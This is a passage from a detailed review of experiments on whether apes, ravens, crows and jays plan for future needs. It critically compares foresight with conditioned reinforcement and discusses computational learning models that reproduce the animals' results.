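He then describes Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo that did look after a tool. Riau was using a long, heavy stick to rake in fruit when, without any training, he began to wedge it into the mesh of his enclosure between servings. Mulcahy tested this with a one-minute wait after each serving. Riau wedged the stick into the mesh in 59 of 60 waits when more fruit was to come, but in only 1 of 12 when he had seen that the container was empty. In a second experiment, he never did this with a smaller, lighter stick, which he could easily hold. Riau evidently stored the heavy stick depending on whether he would need it again, but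 he needed it within a minute, and he wanted the fruit throughout.

### A hose now, soup later

In 2008 Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath published four experiments with two chimpanzees, Linda and Maria-Magdalena, and an orangutan, Naong, at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* quotes them as claiming "conclusive evidence" of advanced planning in other species.

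The apes first learned to suck fruit soup out of an apparatus through a plastic hose. In the test, an ape could take one of four objects, including the hose. The apparatus was out of sight in another room, and the ape reached it about an hour later. Linda and Naong each chose the hose, kept it and used it on 11 of 14 trials, and Maria-Magdalena did so on 12. Every ape in Mulcahy and Call's first test except Dokana scored lower. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, suggest that choosing one object from a tray may be clearer and less distracting for an ape than being left alone with several.

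The second experiment added a grape to the objects on offer. An ape that took it could eat it at once but would get no soup. All three apes took the hose about as often as before. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of research on animal memory, cites this preference for a tool over an immediate reward when discussing whether animals prepare for future problems. The apes did pass up a small reward for a larger one. But if the hose had repeatedly led to a helping of soup, conditioned reinforcement could have made it worth more to them than one grape, without their needing to think about the soup.

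The Osvaths' third experiment tested whether the hose had become a treat in its own right. If it had, an ape should want a second hose, just as it would want a second grape. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, report that the apes valued several identical hoses no more than a single one when they needed only one.

In the last experiment, the apes chose among unfamiliar objects and usually picked one that would work as a straw. They had never gotten soup by using these objects, so the objects could not have gained value from being paired with soup. But they could have gained it by looking like the hose, since animals often respond to a new thing as they do to a similar one. Bräuer and Call also mention an objection that William Roberts and Miranda Feeney raised against the ape studies in general. An ape may choose a tool because it understands what the tool is good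 for, without anticipating that it will use the tool an hour later.

Suddendorf, Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker reviewed the four experiments one by one in 2009 and did not accept that the apes had imagined the future. Mathias Osvath replied in 2010 that they had overlooked how the experiments control for one another. His reply is a good answer to a critic who needs a new explanation for each experiment, but it is less effective against a single explanation that covers most of them. Conditioned reinforcement, with some generalisation to similar objects, accounts for every result except the apes' indifference to spare hoses.

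Osvath also argued that associative learning would make the apes less interested in the hose over time, because choosing it brought no immediate food. That would be true if only immediate rewards counted. But the apes kept getting soup through the hose throughout the experiment, and under conditioned reinforcement each helping renews the hose's value.

Suddendorf and Corballis argue that only a single trial can show this kind of foresight, because on later trials the animal may be repeating what has worked. Scarf and colleagues describe one such test with children, who saw a locked box, played in another room for fifteen minutes and then chose one of four keys to take back. Among four-year-olds, 65% chose the right key, compared with only 29% of three-year-olds, who were hardly better than guessing. Scarf and colleagues consider the single-trial demand unrealistic for apes because nobody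 can tell an ape what is about to happen, but Raby's jays met it without language.

Scarf and colleagues make a better argument from the failure of monkeys. Six long-tailed macaques had 17 trials each with a delay of only five minutes, and none ever succeeded. Monkeys are good at associative learning, so some should have passed if that were enough. But Osvath and Persson note that macaques did manage such a task after extensive step-by-step training. Learning can therefore produce the behaviour, and apes may just need less of it, perhaps because they carry objects more readily.

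*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports that researchers still disagree about planning in animals. It describes one persistent concern, that apes and birds choose the tool because they value it more than the other objects at that moment.

### Tokens that chimpanzees did not keep

In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task*, Dufour and Sterck (2008) tested chimpanzees that had learned over many training sessions to hand a particular kind of object to a human in return for food. When the chimpanzees had to collect the object an hour before the human would ask for it, all of them failed. If past reward were enough to make apes keep an object, they should have kept this one too.

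Dufour and Sterck also gave ten chimpanzees a task in which they could use a hook an hour later to bring a bottle of juice within reach. Willy succeeded on 7 of 17 trials, Thomas and Juus on 5 each, and the other seven never did. Dufour and Sterck conclude that chimpanzees can plan when the outcome depends only on their own behaviour. That seems generous, because the group succeeded on 17 of 170 trials (10%), slightly less than the one in eight that Scarf and colleagues expect from chance, and only Willy did reliably better than chance.

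The tokens are harder for critics of ape foresight to explain. A chimpanzee that grabs whatever has brought food most often should have grabbed them. Bräuer and Call suggest that the chimpanzees may have failed to take the tokens because of their training. The tokens had always been available when the chimpanzees needed them, so the animals had never had to bring one, and long practice may have made them inflexible.

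Osvath and Persson repeated the exchange task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, using a metal strip as the token and a delay of fifteen minutes. Training took only 5 to 14 trials per animal. When the apes could take just one of four objects, the orangutan Naong chose the strip and later exchanged it on 11 of 13 trials, and the chimpanzee Manda did so on 9 of 13. The other orangutan, Dunja, chose the strip on 11 of 14 trials but never exchanged it, because each time she went over to Naong and he took it from her. In a second version, the apes could take as many objects as they liked. Manda took the strip on all 12 trials but exchanged it on only 6, while the other chimpanzee, Maria-Magdalena, took it on 7 of 12 and exchanged it each time.

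Apes can therefore do what Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees did not, possibly because the apes at Furuvik routinely trade objects with their keepers. It is unclear whether they planned the exchange. In the first version, Manda chose wrongly on trials 1, 2, 3 and 5, and correctly on all the others. She may have needed a few trials to learn that an exchange would follow, or the bananas she received may have strengthened her choice of the strip. As with the satiated jays, she got the information and the reward at the same time. Osvath and Persson acknowledge that their study cannot show which strategy the apes used.

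### Making tools in advance

An ape may keep a pipe because it likes the pipe, rather than because it plans to use it later. Bräuer and Call therefore gave apes raw material that was useless until the apes worked on it. They took the idea partly from reports of a zoo chimpanzee that prepared stones to throw at visitors.

Fourteen chimpanzees, seven orangutans and four bonobos at Leipzig Zoo took part. The apparatus had eight tubes, each of which could hold a grape. An ape could free a grape by pushing a stick into the tube, but it could not get the stick back, so eight grapes required eight sticks. At the start of a trial the ape received two boards of soft wood, which it could split into sticks with its teeth. A barrier then blocked the tubes for eight minutes, after which they were open for two minutes, or 50 seconds in some sessions. On a third of the trials all eight tubes held a grape,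 and on another third only one did. On the rest, the grapes lay on a table where the ape would be able to pick them up without a tool.

The apes made sticks ahead of time on more trials when all eight tubes held grapes than in either other condition. Even then they made fewer than two on average, and they made no more when they had only 50 seconds to use them. They had little need to make extras in advance, since a skilled ape could make another stick in five to ten seconds while the tubes were open.

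In the 50-second sessions, apes that had prepared sticks did not get significantly more grapes than apes that had not. Bräuer and Call take this as a sign that the coming task, rather than the amount of reward, led the apes to prepare. Extra grapes are very unlikely to have taught them to prepare. But the training had linked a grape in a tube with splitting a board, so a row of eight grapes may have triggered that habit more strongly than grapes on a table did.

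According to the published results, the apes in the 50-second sessions made more sticks when they needed none than when they needed one. This may be an error, since it would be odd behaviour for a planner and conflicts with the paper's discussion.

### Hungry then and hungry now

The evidence for foresight in apes comes from few animals, and often from the same ones. Dokana, Kuno and Joey were in both Leipzig studies, and Naong and Maria-Magdalena were in both Furuvik studies. All the apes had practised with the tool, the token or the apparatus before the test. This was hard to avoid, because an ape that doesn't know what a hose is for has no reason to save it, but it means every ape already had a history of reward when its test began.

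These experiments would not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis even with more animals and less training, because the apes already wanted the food when they chose the tool. An ape that sees grapes behind a panel and takes the pipe that releases them is acting on a current desire, which it still has an hour later. This is consistent with the hypothesis, however long the wait. The same is true of the choice between the hose and the grape, since an ape with an appetite for fruit was choosing between a little fruit now and more later.

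Mulcahy and Call used juice instead of grapes in their third experiment, which leaves the same gap. Suddendorf objected that the apes may have been thirsty for juice at the time, according to a magazine article that Baxter reposted on a psychology forum. Bräuer and Call concede that the apes in their own study were probably eager for grapes the whole time they were making sticks.

To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could let an ape drink fruit soup until it wanted no more, and then offer it the hose along with other objects. The ape would be hungry again by the time it reached the apparatus. An ape that took the hose the first time might still be acting on the hose's learned value, so the experimenter would also need to offer a second tool, for a different food that the ape wanted now but would not want later. The satiated jays faced much the same choice between two foods.

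An experiment with squirrel monkeys came closer to such a test than the ape experiments did. Bräuer and Call describe a 2006 study in which Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts took away a monkey's water bottle and offered it a smaller or a larger amount of a food that causes thirst. If the monkey took the smaller amount, it got its water back sooner. The monkeys normally preferred more food, but they came to choose less, even though they were not yet thirsty. Rhesus monkeys and rats did not show the same foresight in similar tests. Critics reply that the squirrel monkeys could have learned to take less by trial and error, since taking the larger amount left them thirsty for longer each time.

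## Ravens that choose tools and tokens

Ravens hoard food as jays do, so an experiment on what they hide might reveal an ability that works only for hoarding. *Planning and inhibition in corvids* (Kabadayi, 2017) recounts that Suddendorf called such narrow abilities "laser-beam cognition". Researchers can avoid this problem by giving birds a task that evolution can't have prepared them for. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. If a raven saves a stone for a puzzle box, or a bottle cap for a person who gives food in exchange, an instinct for the task can't explain its success.

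Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens both of these problems in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), copying much of the procedure from the ape experiments. Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, but only four did each task, because Siden was too afraid of the puzzle box to do the tool task and Embla had not been trained to barter.

### The stone and the bottle cap

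In the tool task, a raven first learned to get food out of a box by putting a stone into it. Kabadayi and Osvath count five training trials, while Lind counts at least eight. The next day the raven saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the experimenters took the box away while it watched. An hour later, in a different place, they let it take one item from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back fifteen minutes after the choice. Each bird had 14 trials but saw the box at the start of only the first.

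In the bartering task, each raven first had 35 trials in which it traded a bottle cap for immediate food. Before the first test, the experimenter asked for a cap when the bird had none. An hour later, someone who had never traded with the birds offered three trays in a row, each with a cap and three useless objects. The trading experimenter appeared fifteen minutes later, at a spot the bird could not see from where it had chosen. Each bird had 36 choices over 12 trials.

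Kabadayi and Osvath then lengthened the wait to 17 hours, including a night. In another test they kept the wait at 15 minutes but added a small treat to the tray, so a bird had to give up food now for better food later. In the last test the treat stayed, but the bird could use the stone or cap almost at once. The totals for all the birds were as follows.

| Test | Correct by chance | Stone chosen | Chosen stone used | Cap chosen | Chosen cap exchanged |
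|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 25% | 50 of 56 | 43 of 50 | 143 of 144 | 111 of 143 |
| 17-hour wait | 25% | 17 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, with treat | 20% | 31 of 42 | 30 of 31 | 41 of 56 | 37 of 41 |
| Very short wait, with treat | 20% | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |

Every bird chose correctly more often than chance in every test it took. The numbers for the stone are lower after the first row because a female called None worked out how to open the box without the stone, so the researchers dropped her from the later tool tests.

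These scores are much better than most of the apes'. But, as with the apes, success after a night shows little more than success after a short wait.

The ravens chose the right object on all eight of their first trials (three birds did both tasks and two did one). Guessing would produce eight correct choices about once in 65,000 attempts. The birds then used the object on six of the eight trials. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the ravens' behaviour did not come from habit formation. The birds can't have formed a habit during the test itself, but every bird, like the apes, had earned food with its object before the first test.

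It's also unclear what a raven could have foreseen on its first trial. It had watched someone take the box away and had never been through a trial in which the box returned after a wait. It may have expected the box to come back at some point, since the box had appeared before, but it couldn't have known that this would happen in fifteen minutes.

Hoarding may also have helped the birds. They kept their objects safe by hiding them, which they had not done in training. Ravens have no instinct to choose bottle caps, but once a raven has a cap that it values, it might hide it anyway.

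### Objects that are attractive in themselves

The psychologists Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf challenged the planning interpretation in 2017. Redshaw and Taylor's central objection, as reported in Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, was that the ravens could have learned to associate the tool with very good food. Hampton (2019) states in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the study does not demonstrate planning.

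This is the conditioned reinforcement explanation again, and the ravens' training makes it more plausible than it was for the apes. A raven had traded the cap for food 35 times before its first test. According to Lind, it had also spent five minutes with the useless objects without getting anything for them, so it had a chance to learn that they were worthless. So only one of the four objects on the tray had earned the raven a reward before.

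The scores fit this explanation well. After 35 rewarded trials with the cap, the birds chose it 143 times out of 144. After far fewer with the stone, they chose it 50 times out of 56. Foresight doesn't obviously predict this difference, though a bird that plans might also do better with the object it knows best.

Redshaw and Taylor suggested two controls. One is to offer a second stone to a raven that already has one. The second stone would have the same pleasant associations but no further use. The Osvaths did something like this with the apes' spare hoses. This control would not have worked with the caps, because the birds could trade several of them and each one brought more food. Redshaw also suggested destroying the box in front of the bird. A raven that wanted the stone only for the box should then lose interest in the stone, while a raven that had come to like stones should still take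 one.

### Kabadayi and Osvath's reply

Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) stood by their conclusion in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. Their main evidence against the objection had come from the two tests with the treat.

When the tray held the treat but no stone or cap, the ravens took the treat every time. When the stone or cap was there as well, they passed up the treat on about 74% of trials. Kabadayi argues in his thesis that if the stone were more rewarding in itself than the treat, the birds should always have taken it. I don't find this convincing, because learning models normally include some variation in choice, so an animal that has learned the value of two things may not choose the better one every time. If the stone were worth somewhat more than the treat, the birds would choose it on most trials but not all, which is consistent with the 74% result.

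Giving up the treat doesn't require foresight either. Lind points out that young predators learn to stalk and wait because waiting eventually gets them food, even though it brings none at the time. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 overview, describes experiments in which ravens and carrion crows also waited, leaving a reward uncollected for several minutes to get a better one.

The test with the very short wait is a better answer to the objection that the ravens simply liked the objects. Kabadayi and Osvath reason that an object with a fixed value should be equally tempting whether the bird can use it now or in fifteen minutes. But the ravens chose the stone or cap about three times in four when the wait was fifteen minutes, and every time when it was very short. They seem to have been sensitive to how long they had to wait for the better food, which a simple liking for the objects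 can't explain.

Besides the change in the wait, the birds now walked past the box or the trading experimenter on the way to the tray, and seeing either could have prompted them to take the matching object. They were also more experienced, because this was, according to Lind, the last of the four tests, and each earlier success had brought more food. An experimenter could separate these effects by having the birds walk past the box in both conditions and alternating short and long waits from trial to trial.

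Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Kabadayi defines it as making decisions that affect future outcomes at a different location from where the animal decides. He and Osvath count such planning as flexible only if it extends across different kinds of task, including ones for which the animal has no inborn tendency. They think flexible planning requires a mental representation of the distant event, but an agent can meet Kabadayi's definition without one. The model-free agent in the three rooms does so, since its decisions affect later outcomes in another room. Lind also built a learning model that matches the ravens' behaviour without simulating the future.

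The ravens clearly plan flexibly in Kabadayi's sense, but that doesn't settle whether they have foresight, as he partly concedes. He writes that the study shows ravens and apes behave similarly, and that other experiments must establish whether the mechanisms are similar. He also acknowledges that the tray of objects may have reminded the birds of a particular task.

Kabadayi also suggests that the treat helps address the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because it sets a present desire against a future one. But a raven that takes a treat whenever the tray holds nothing better evidently wants food already, so the test has the same gap as the apes' choice between the grape and the hose. His complaint that nobody has made clear what counts as a "future need" is stronger, since people's own plans often begin with something they feel at the moment.

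### Four-year-olds and the wrong token

If past reward is enough to pass this kind of test, people might pass it that way too. Katherine Dickerson, James Ainge and Amanda Seed investigated this with children in 2018. Their University of St Andrews paper, *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, describes how they taught the children to work two vending machines, one with a triangular token and the other with a square one. They then took the triangle machine away. Later, each child could choose a triangle, a square or a third shape.

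Only the square was still useful, and most children aged five to seven took it. Four-year-olds were as likely to take the triangle as the square. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, a 2020 study that discusses the result, says the four-year-olds hadn't forgotten which machine was left. Seed thinks the token's past value mattered more to them than what they could do with it next.

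In the usual version of the test, only one object has ever been useful. Researchers had concluded from such tests that children can plan at about age four. Dickerson's result shows that passing isn't sufficient evidence of foresight, because a child who ignores the future and takes the most valuable object will also pass. It also weakens Kabadayi and Osvath's comparison, in which ravens did better than four-year-olds. The result implies that the ravens' test could not have detected reliance on past reward, but it doesn't show that the ravens relied on it.

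The ravens did use their objects more reliably than the children. *Moving beyond "Spoon" tasks* (Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas, 2023) reports that when the children in Dickerson's study got back to the machine, between 9% and 37% of those aged three to six used their token without a reminder, compared with 70% of seven-year-olds. After a fifteen-minute wait, the ravens used the stone on 43 of the 50 occasions when they had chosen it. But the children may have been unsure whether they were allowed to use the token, and the ravens had many trials to practise.

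Kabadayi and Osvath could have run Dickerson's test with little extra work. The ravens Rickard, Juno and None had learned to use both the stone and the cap. If the experimenters had put both objects on one tray and let the bird know whether to expect the box or the trader, it could not have known which to take from past reward alone.

### Crows with a choice of tools

Markus Boeckle led an experiment of this kind on New Caledonian crows. He had welcomed the raven study but wondered whether its five birds were exceptionally intelligent for their species. His co-authors included Clayton, whose work on jays had supported claims that animals plan, and Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised such claims. The team registered the crow experiment before running it.

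Unlike ravens, New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, so this experiment lacks the advantage of an unfamiliar kind of task, but it requires a much stricter choice. The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to work a dispenser. Wild New Caledonian crows are not known to use stones as tools.

The crows then learned the order of events, using only the tube. A bird looked at the tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose from a tray holding a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a bit of apple, and ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. If the tube held meat, which crows love, the bird did best to take the stick. On other trials the tube held apple and the tray held meat, so the bird did best to take the meat and ignore the tube. This training deals with the problem of the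 ravens' first trial, because a crow that passed it had good reason to expect to return to whatever it had just seen.

For the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform on half the trials and with the dispenser on the other half. This made the stick useless, though it had brought the crows the most food in the training just before. Of the nine crows that began, three never learned to use the tools properly and two never learned the sequence. The remaining four had ten test trials each.

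| Crow | Correct choices out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Neptune | 9 |
| Triton | 7 |
| Uranus | 7 |
| Saturn | 3 |

A bird that guessed among five objects would get seven or more right less than one time in a thousand. But no bird ever chose the ball or the apple, so the birds may have been choosing among only three tools. A bird guessing among three would still get seven or more right only about one time in fifty. A harsher assumption is that the crows had learned to avoid the stick when they had not seen the tube, and then guessed between the stone and the hook. In that case, Triton's and Uranus's scores would each occur about one time in six, and only Neptune's would be hard to explain by luck.

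The experiment rules out the simplest version of the objection to the raven study. If each tool had a fixed attraction based on past reward, the crows would have kept taking the stick. They also couldn't have succeeded by taking whichever tool had worked most recently, because the right tool changed from one trial to the next. Three of the four birds must have used their memory of what they had seen five minutes earlier. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) provide other evidence that this species can keep an absent part of a problem in mind. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, they tested crows on problems in which no stage was visible from any other.

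A subtler kind of association could still explain the result. The crows had learned in training that the stone goes with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. Seeing the platform might therefore make the stone more attractive for the next few minutes, whether or not the crow expected to return to the platform. Atance and colleagues raise the same possibility for children, who could match a square key to the square keyhole they had just seen. The crow researchers think associative learning is unlikely but acknowledge that they can't completely exclude it.

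They propose the same control that Redshaw wanted for the ravens, removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses. A crow that had merely matched the tool to the apparatus would still take the stone, while a crow with foresight would see that the stone was now useless and take the food on the tray. The experimenters would need to offer a better food than apple, since no crow in the study ever took the apple.

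## Learning models that reproduce the results without foresight

Critics of the tool experiments argue that conditioned reinforcement could have made the pipe, the hose or the stone attractive before the test began. This explanation is hard to check when stated only in words, because it doesn't specify how attractive the object should become or how many rewards that takes. Johan Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, made it more precise by putting a learning model through the same training and tests as the Leipzig apes and the ravens. The model, which Lind had published with two colleagues in 2016, cannot simulate future events.

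### How a tool becomes valuable

The simulated animal stores two kinds of value. The value of an act, v, belongs to doing something in response to a stimulus, such as picking up a tool on seeing it. The value of a stimulus, w, belongs to something the animal perceives, such as the sight of a puzzle box. Suppose the animal perceives S, performs the act B and then perceives S′. Both values move part of the way towards what S′ is worth:

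change in v(S, B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a box or a stone. The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that each experience closes. Conditioned reinforcement comes from the term w(S′), which lets a stimulus with no inborn value reward the act that led to it.

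The animal then chooses among the available acts with the following probabilities:

probability of B = exp(β × v(S, B)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × v(S, B′)) over every available act B′

If β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always takes the act with the highest value. Lind set β to 1, which makes an act about 2.7 times as likely as one whose value is 1 lower.

We can work out by hand how the values change for an animal that picks up a tool, comes to the box, uses the tool and gets food. Following Lind, we set α to 0.2, the value of the food to 6, and the starting value of taking the tool to 1. Stimulus values start at 0, and we ignore the small penalty that Lind attached to each act.

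| | Value of the box (w) | Value of taking the tool (v) | The same without stimulus values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After trial 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After trial 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| After trial 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |

On the first trial, taking the tool leads only to the box, which has no value yet, so the value of taking the tool falls to 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. The animal then uses the tool and gets food, and the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of taking it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88. By the third trial the box is worth 2.16, and the value of taking the tool rises to 0.88 + 0.2 × (2.16 − 0.88) = 1.14. With further training it approaches 6, the value of the food.

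The last column shows what happens if the animal learns only from the inborn value of whatever comes next. Food never comes directly after taking the tool, so the value of taking it keeps falling. Mathias Osvath argued that associative learning should cause this kind of decline, making apes lose interest in the hose. When Lind ran the simpler model on the raven experiments, the simulated birds didn't learn to prefer the stone or the cap, and they took the small treat more and more often.

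### The fit to apes and ravens

Lind simulated 500 animals for each experiment and assumed that they started with no preference for the useful object. He used the same settings for apes and ravens, which makes the comparison fairly demanding because he could not adjust the model to each species.

The number of training trials explains much of the ravens' choices. Lind assumed that the birds had five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects, which lowers the value of taking one from 1 to 0.33. The choice rule then gives these results for a tray with one useful object and three useless ones, again ignoring costs.

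| Object | Rewarded training trials | Value of taking it | Predicted choices | Ravens' choices after a 15-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | 35 | 5.98 | 99% | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Stone | 8 | 3.15 | 85% | 50 of 56 (89%) |

The prediction for the stone depends heavily on how much training the birds had. It falls to 62% with the five trials that Kabadayi and Osvath count, instead of Lind's eight.

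Lind's full simulations also reproduced several differences between the tests. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, which had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The simulated apes improved during the two experiments with the pipe and did worse when they switched to the hook, as the real apes did.

The simulated ravens almost always chose the stone or cap when they could use it at once, but did so less often when they had to wait and the tray also held a treat. Kabadayi and Osvath had argued that an object with a fixed value should be equally tempting in both cases. In Lind's model the value isn't fixed, because a raven that had to wait handled the object once without reward before handling it again later with reward, while a raven that didn't have to wait got food after every correct choice.

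The model fits other results less well. The simulated birds chose the stone less often than the real ravens did. Lind suggests that the real ravens may have had an advantage because they had grown up among people and already knew many kinds of objects, experiments and rewards. The model overestimated how often the ravens would choose the cap. A treat has a value of 2 in the model, so a bird with 35 rewarded exchanges should still choose the cap about 97% of the time. The real ravens chose it on 41 of 56 trials, or 73%. The model also outperformed the apes in their fourth experiment, where food appeared if the ape had merely brought back the hook. Lind notes that a larger penalty for fruitless acts would bring the model closer to the apes, but this adjustment gives the model only weak support because it was proposed after the result was known.

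Lind compared his curves with the animals' average scores and gave no statistical measure of the fit. His results show that conditioned reinforcement can produce roughly the right behaviour with reasonable settings. He had no model of a foresighted animal, so he could not show that conditioned reinforcement predicts the behaviour better than foresight would.

### A night between choice and reward

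The longest waits in these experiments were 14 hours for the apes and 17 for the ravens. Lind simulated waits with one time step per minute, so 14 hours is 840 steps. During these steps the simulated animal perceives only an unchanging background and its stored values don't fade, so it still prefers the tool when the wait ends.

But in the model, the animal learns to prefer the tool in training, when food follows within moments, and not by connecting the evening's choice with the morning's food. Success in the morning strengthens the preference in the same way, because the animal has the tool in front of it again, uses it on the box and gets food. It would learn just as much if a keeper had brought the tool. The evening's choice led only to the background, as taking a useless ball would have.

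So the model keeps a preference overnight that it had already learned. This is enough to explain the animals' choices, because the apes and ravens had also learned to use their objects without a long wait. It would not explain how an animal learned from scratch to pick up an object that was only useful the next day, if the animal never handled the object near the reward.

The simulations also leave out the task of keeping the tool. Lind assumed that animals already know how to hold objects and move between rooms, and his simulated apes could only take an object, use it or do nothing. The real apes had to carry the pipe out and bring it back, which was a large part of the task. An ape that finds a pipe attractive may well hold on to it, but the simulations don't test this.

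The experiment in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) is a harder test for Lind's model because the useful tool changed from trial to trial. The model has only one value for taking each tool, so it would have failed where three of the four crows succeeded. A learner could match the crows if it remembered the last apparatus and stored a separate value for each combination of apparatus and tool. This would still be associative learning, but it would require a short-term memory that Lind's simulations did not include.

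### A simulated jay

Lind left jays out because his model does not include hunger, and what a jay stores depends on what it has eaten. Johanni Brea and Wulfram Gerstner, neuroscientists in Lausanne, had already begun work on this problem. They later wrote *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) with Nicola Clayton, who had helped run many of the original experiments. They translated 28 published experiments, with 1,568 measured results, into a common computer language and ran simulated birds through them. Eleven experiments tested memory, eleven tested planning, five tested the effect of eating one food until full, and one was a control.

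The main model is a model-free learner with two additions, a separate hunger level for each food and a memory of which food the bird stored where and how long ago. Each combination of food and hiding place also has a caching weight, w, between 0 and 1, and the bird stores more of a food where its weight is higher. When the bird returns to a hiding place, w changes according to what the bird finds there.

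| What the bird finds | Change in the caching weight w |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the food has gone | falls by a fixed fraction of w |
| Spoiled food | falls by a fixed fraction of w |
| Fresh food | rises by a fixed fraction of (1 − w), multiplied by the bird's present desire for that food |

A 2007 experiment by Selvino de Kort and colleagues shows how these rules work. Scrub-jays could store worms in tray A but not in tray B, which had a plastic cover. Before the birds returned the next day, the experimenters moved some birds' worms from A to B. After two rounds, those birds preferred to store worms in B, while birds whose worms had stayed in place still preferred A. In the model, the sight of tray A makes the bird remember the worms it put there. Remembering them reactivates the connections that led it to use A, and finding the tray empty then weakens those connections.

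Unlike Lind's model, the jay model can therefore connect an act with a result that comes a day later, by retrieving the memory of the act when the result arrives. This mechanism expresses the mnemonic association hypothesis in equations. The model also accounts for the behavior of Correia's jays, because finding a food raises that food's weight in the model most when the bird strongly wants it.

The model's memory is quite elaborate. Memories move through seven layers as they age, and the bird can tell roughly how old a memory is from its layer. This allows the model to reproduce an experiment in which jays stored crickets and peanuts on three successive days. On the fourth and fifth days, the jays found that three-day-old crickets had gone bad. On the sixth day, they searched less for the crickets in the last tray, although they had stored those before learning that crickets spoil so quickly.

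*A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model, tested on 22 experiments. Brea and Gerstner note that a learner with a more general memory might also learn to store and recover food, but could need far more practice. They think evolution may have given these birds a specialised memory, since young pinyon jays start storing food at six weeks old. The simulated jay can manage without foresight partly because it starts with so much structure suited to the task.

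### The rule behind the breakfast result

Reward can't explain Raby's experiments, because her birds had never stored or recovered food in either room before the test evening. The simulated birds pass because of another rule, which the modellers built in. While a bird is at a possible hiding place and is very hungry for some food, its weight for storing that food there rises steadily:

rate of change of w = (1 − w) ÷ τ

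The time constant τ ranges from 100 to 500 minutes across simulated birds. The rule applies only when hunger for the food is above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that τ is 300 minutes and that the weight w for pine nuts starts at 0.5 in both end rooms. A bird spends three hungry mornings of two hours each, or 360 minutes, in the room without breakfast. The gap between w and 1 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 × exp(−360/300), which is about 0.15, so w rises to about 0.85. In the other room the bird eats, its hunger drops and w soon stops rising. The bird therefore stores more nuts in the room without breakfast on the sixth evening.

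The same rule reproduces the result of Raby's second experiment. A bird that eats peanuts in one room loses its hunger for peanuts but stays hungry for kibble, so its weight for storing kibble in that room rises. On the test evening, the bird puts kibble in the peanut room and peanuts in the kibble room.

The model thus explains the breakfast results by assuming an inborn tendency to store food where the bird has been hungry. This is a version of the compensatory caching hypothesis, and it may be correct. But Brea, Clayton and Gerstner's general conclusion that model-free reinforcement learning is enough to explain the birds' adaptation to future needs is misleading here. The weight changes with experience, but not because the bird is rewarded for storing food. The explanation assumes that natural selection supplied a rule that happens to lead the bird to store food in the right place.

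In Brea and Gerstner's earlier 2019 model, a bird instead becomes less inclined to store a food where that food is plentiful. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from the 2023 one by feeding the birds before moving them into a stocked room or an empty one. Under the 2019 rule, they would still favour the empty room for storing food. Birds following the 2023 rule would have no reason to, and neither would foresighted birds, since they would expect to arrive with full stomachs.

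Because the newer rule depends on hunger, it imitates foresight closely. It might pass the combined test proposed earlier for jays, in which the birds learn which food they will be full of each morning and then have a single evening to store food. A bird that spent its mornings full of peanuts and hungry for kibble would become more inclined to store kibble where it spent them. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to keep the hiding places out of sight on those mornings.

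### How well the jay model fits

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner compared this learner with a model that plans. The planning model keeps a record of the trays the bird has seen, how hungry it was and what it found. Before storing food, it looks for past moments that resemble the present one, replays up to six of the recorded events that followed, and uses their outcomes to decide where to store. This is a simple form of foresight because the model's choice depends on an outcome it represents in advance.

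The team ran each experiment 1,000 times with as many simulated birds as there had been real ones. They counted a run as a success if all of the experiment's one to three main statistical tests matched the real birds' results, whether significant or not. The learner's average success rates were between 48% and 55%. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced the results of 85 to 90% of the tests. The planning model did no better than the learner.

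The low figure for small groups is mostly a reason for caution about the experiments. If real jays worked exactly like the simulated ones, repeating a typical experiment with the same number of birds would often give a different pattern of significant results. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner suggest that this variability may explain why the six Canada jays failed to prepare for a missing breakfast, though those birds actually favoured the wrong room.

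The higher figure also warrants some caution, because even a slight preference becomes statistically significant in a very large group. Matching a test in this way is therefore better evidence that the model gets the direction of an effect right than that it gets the size right.

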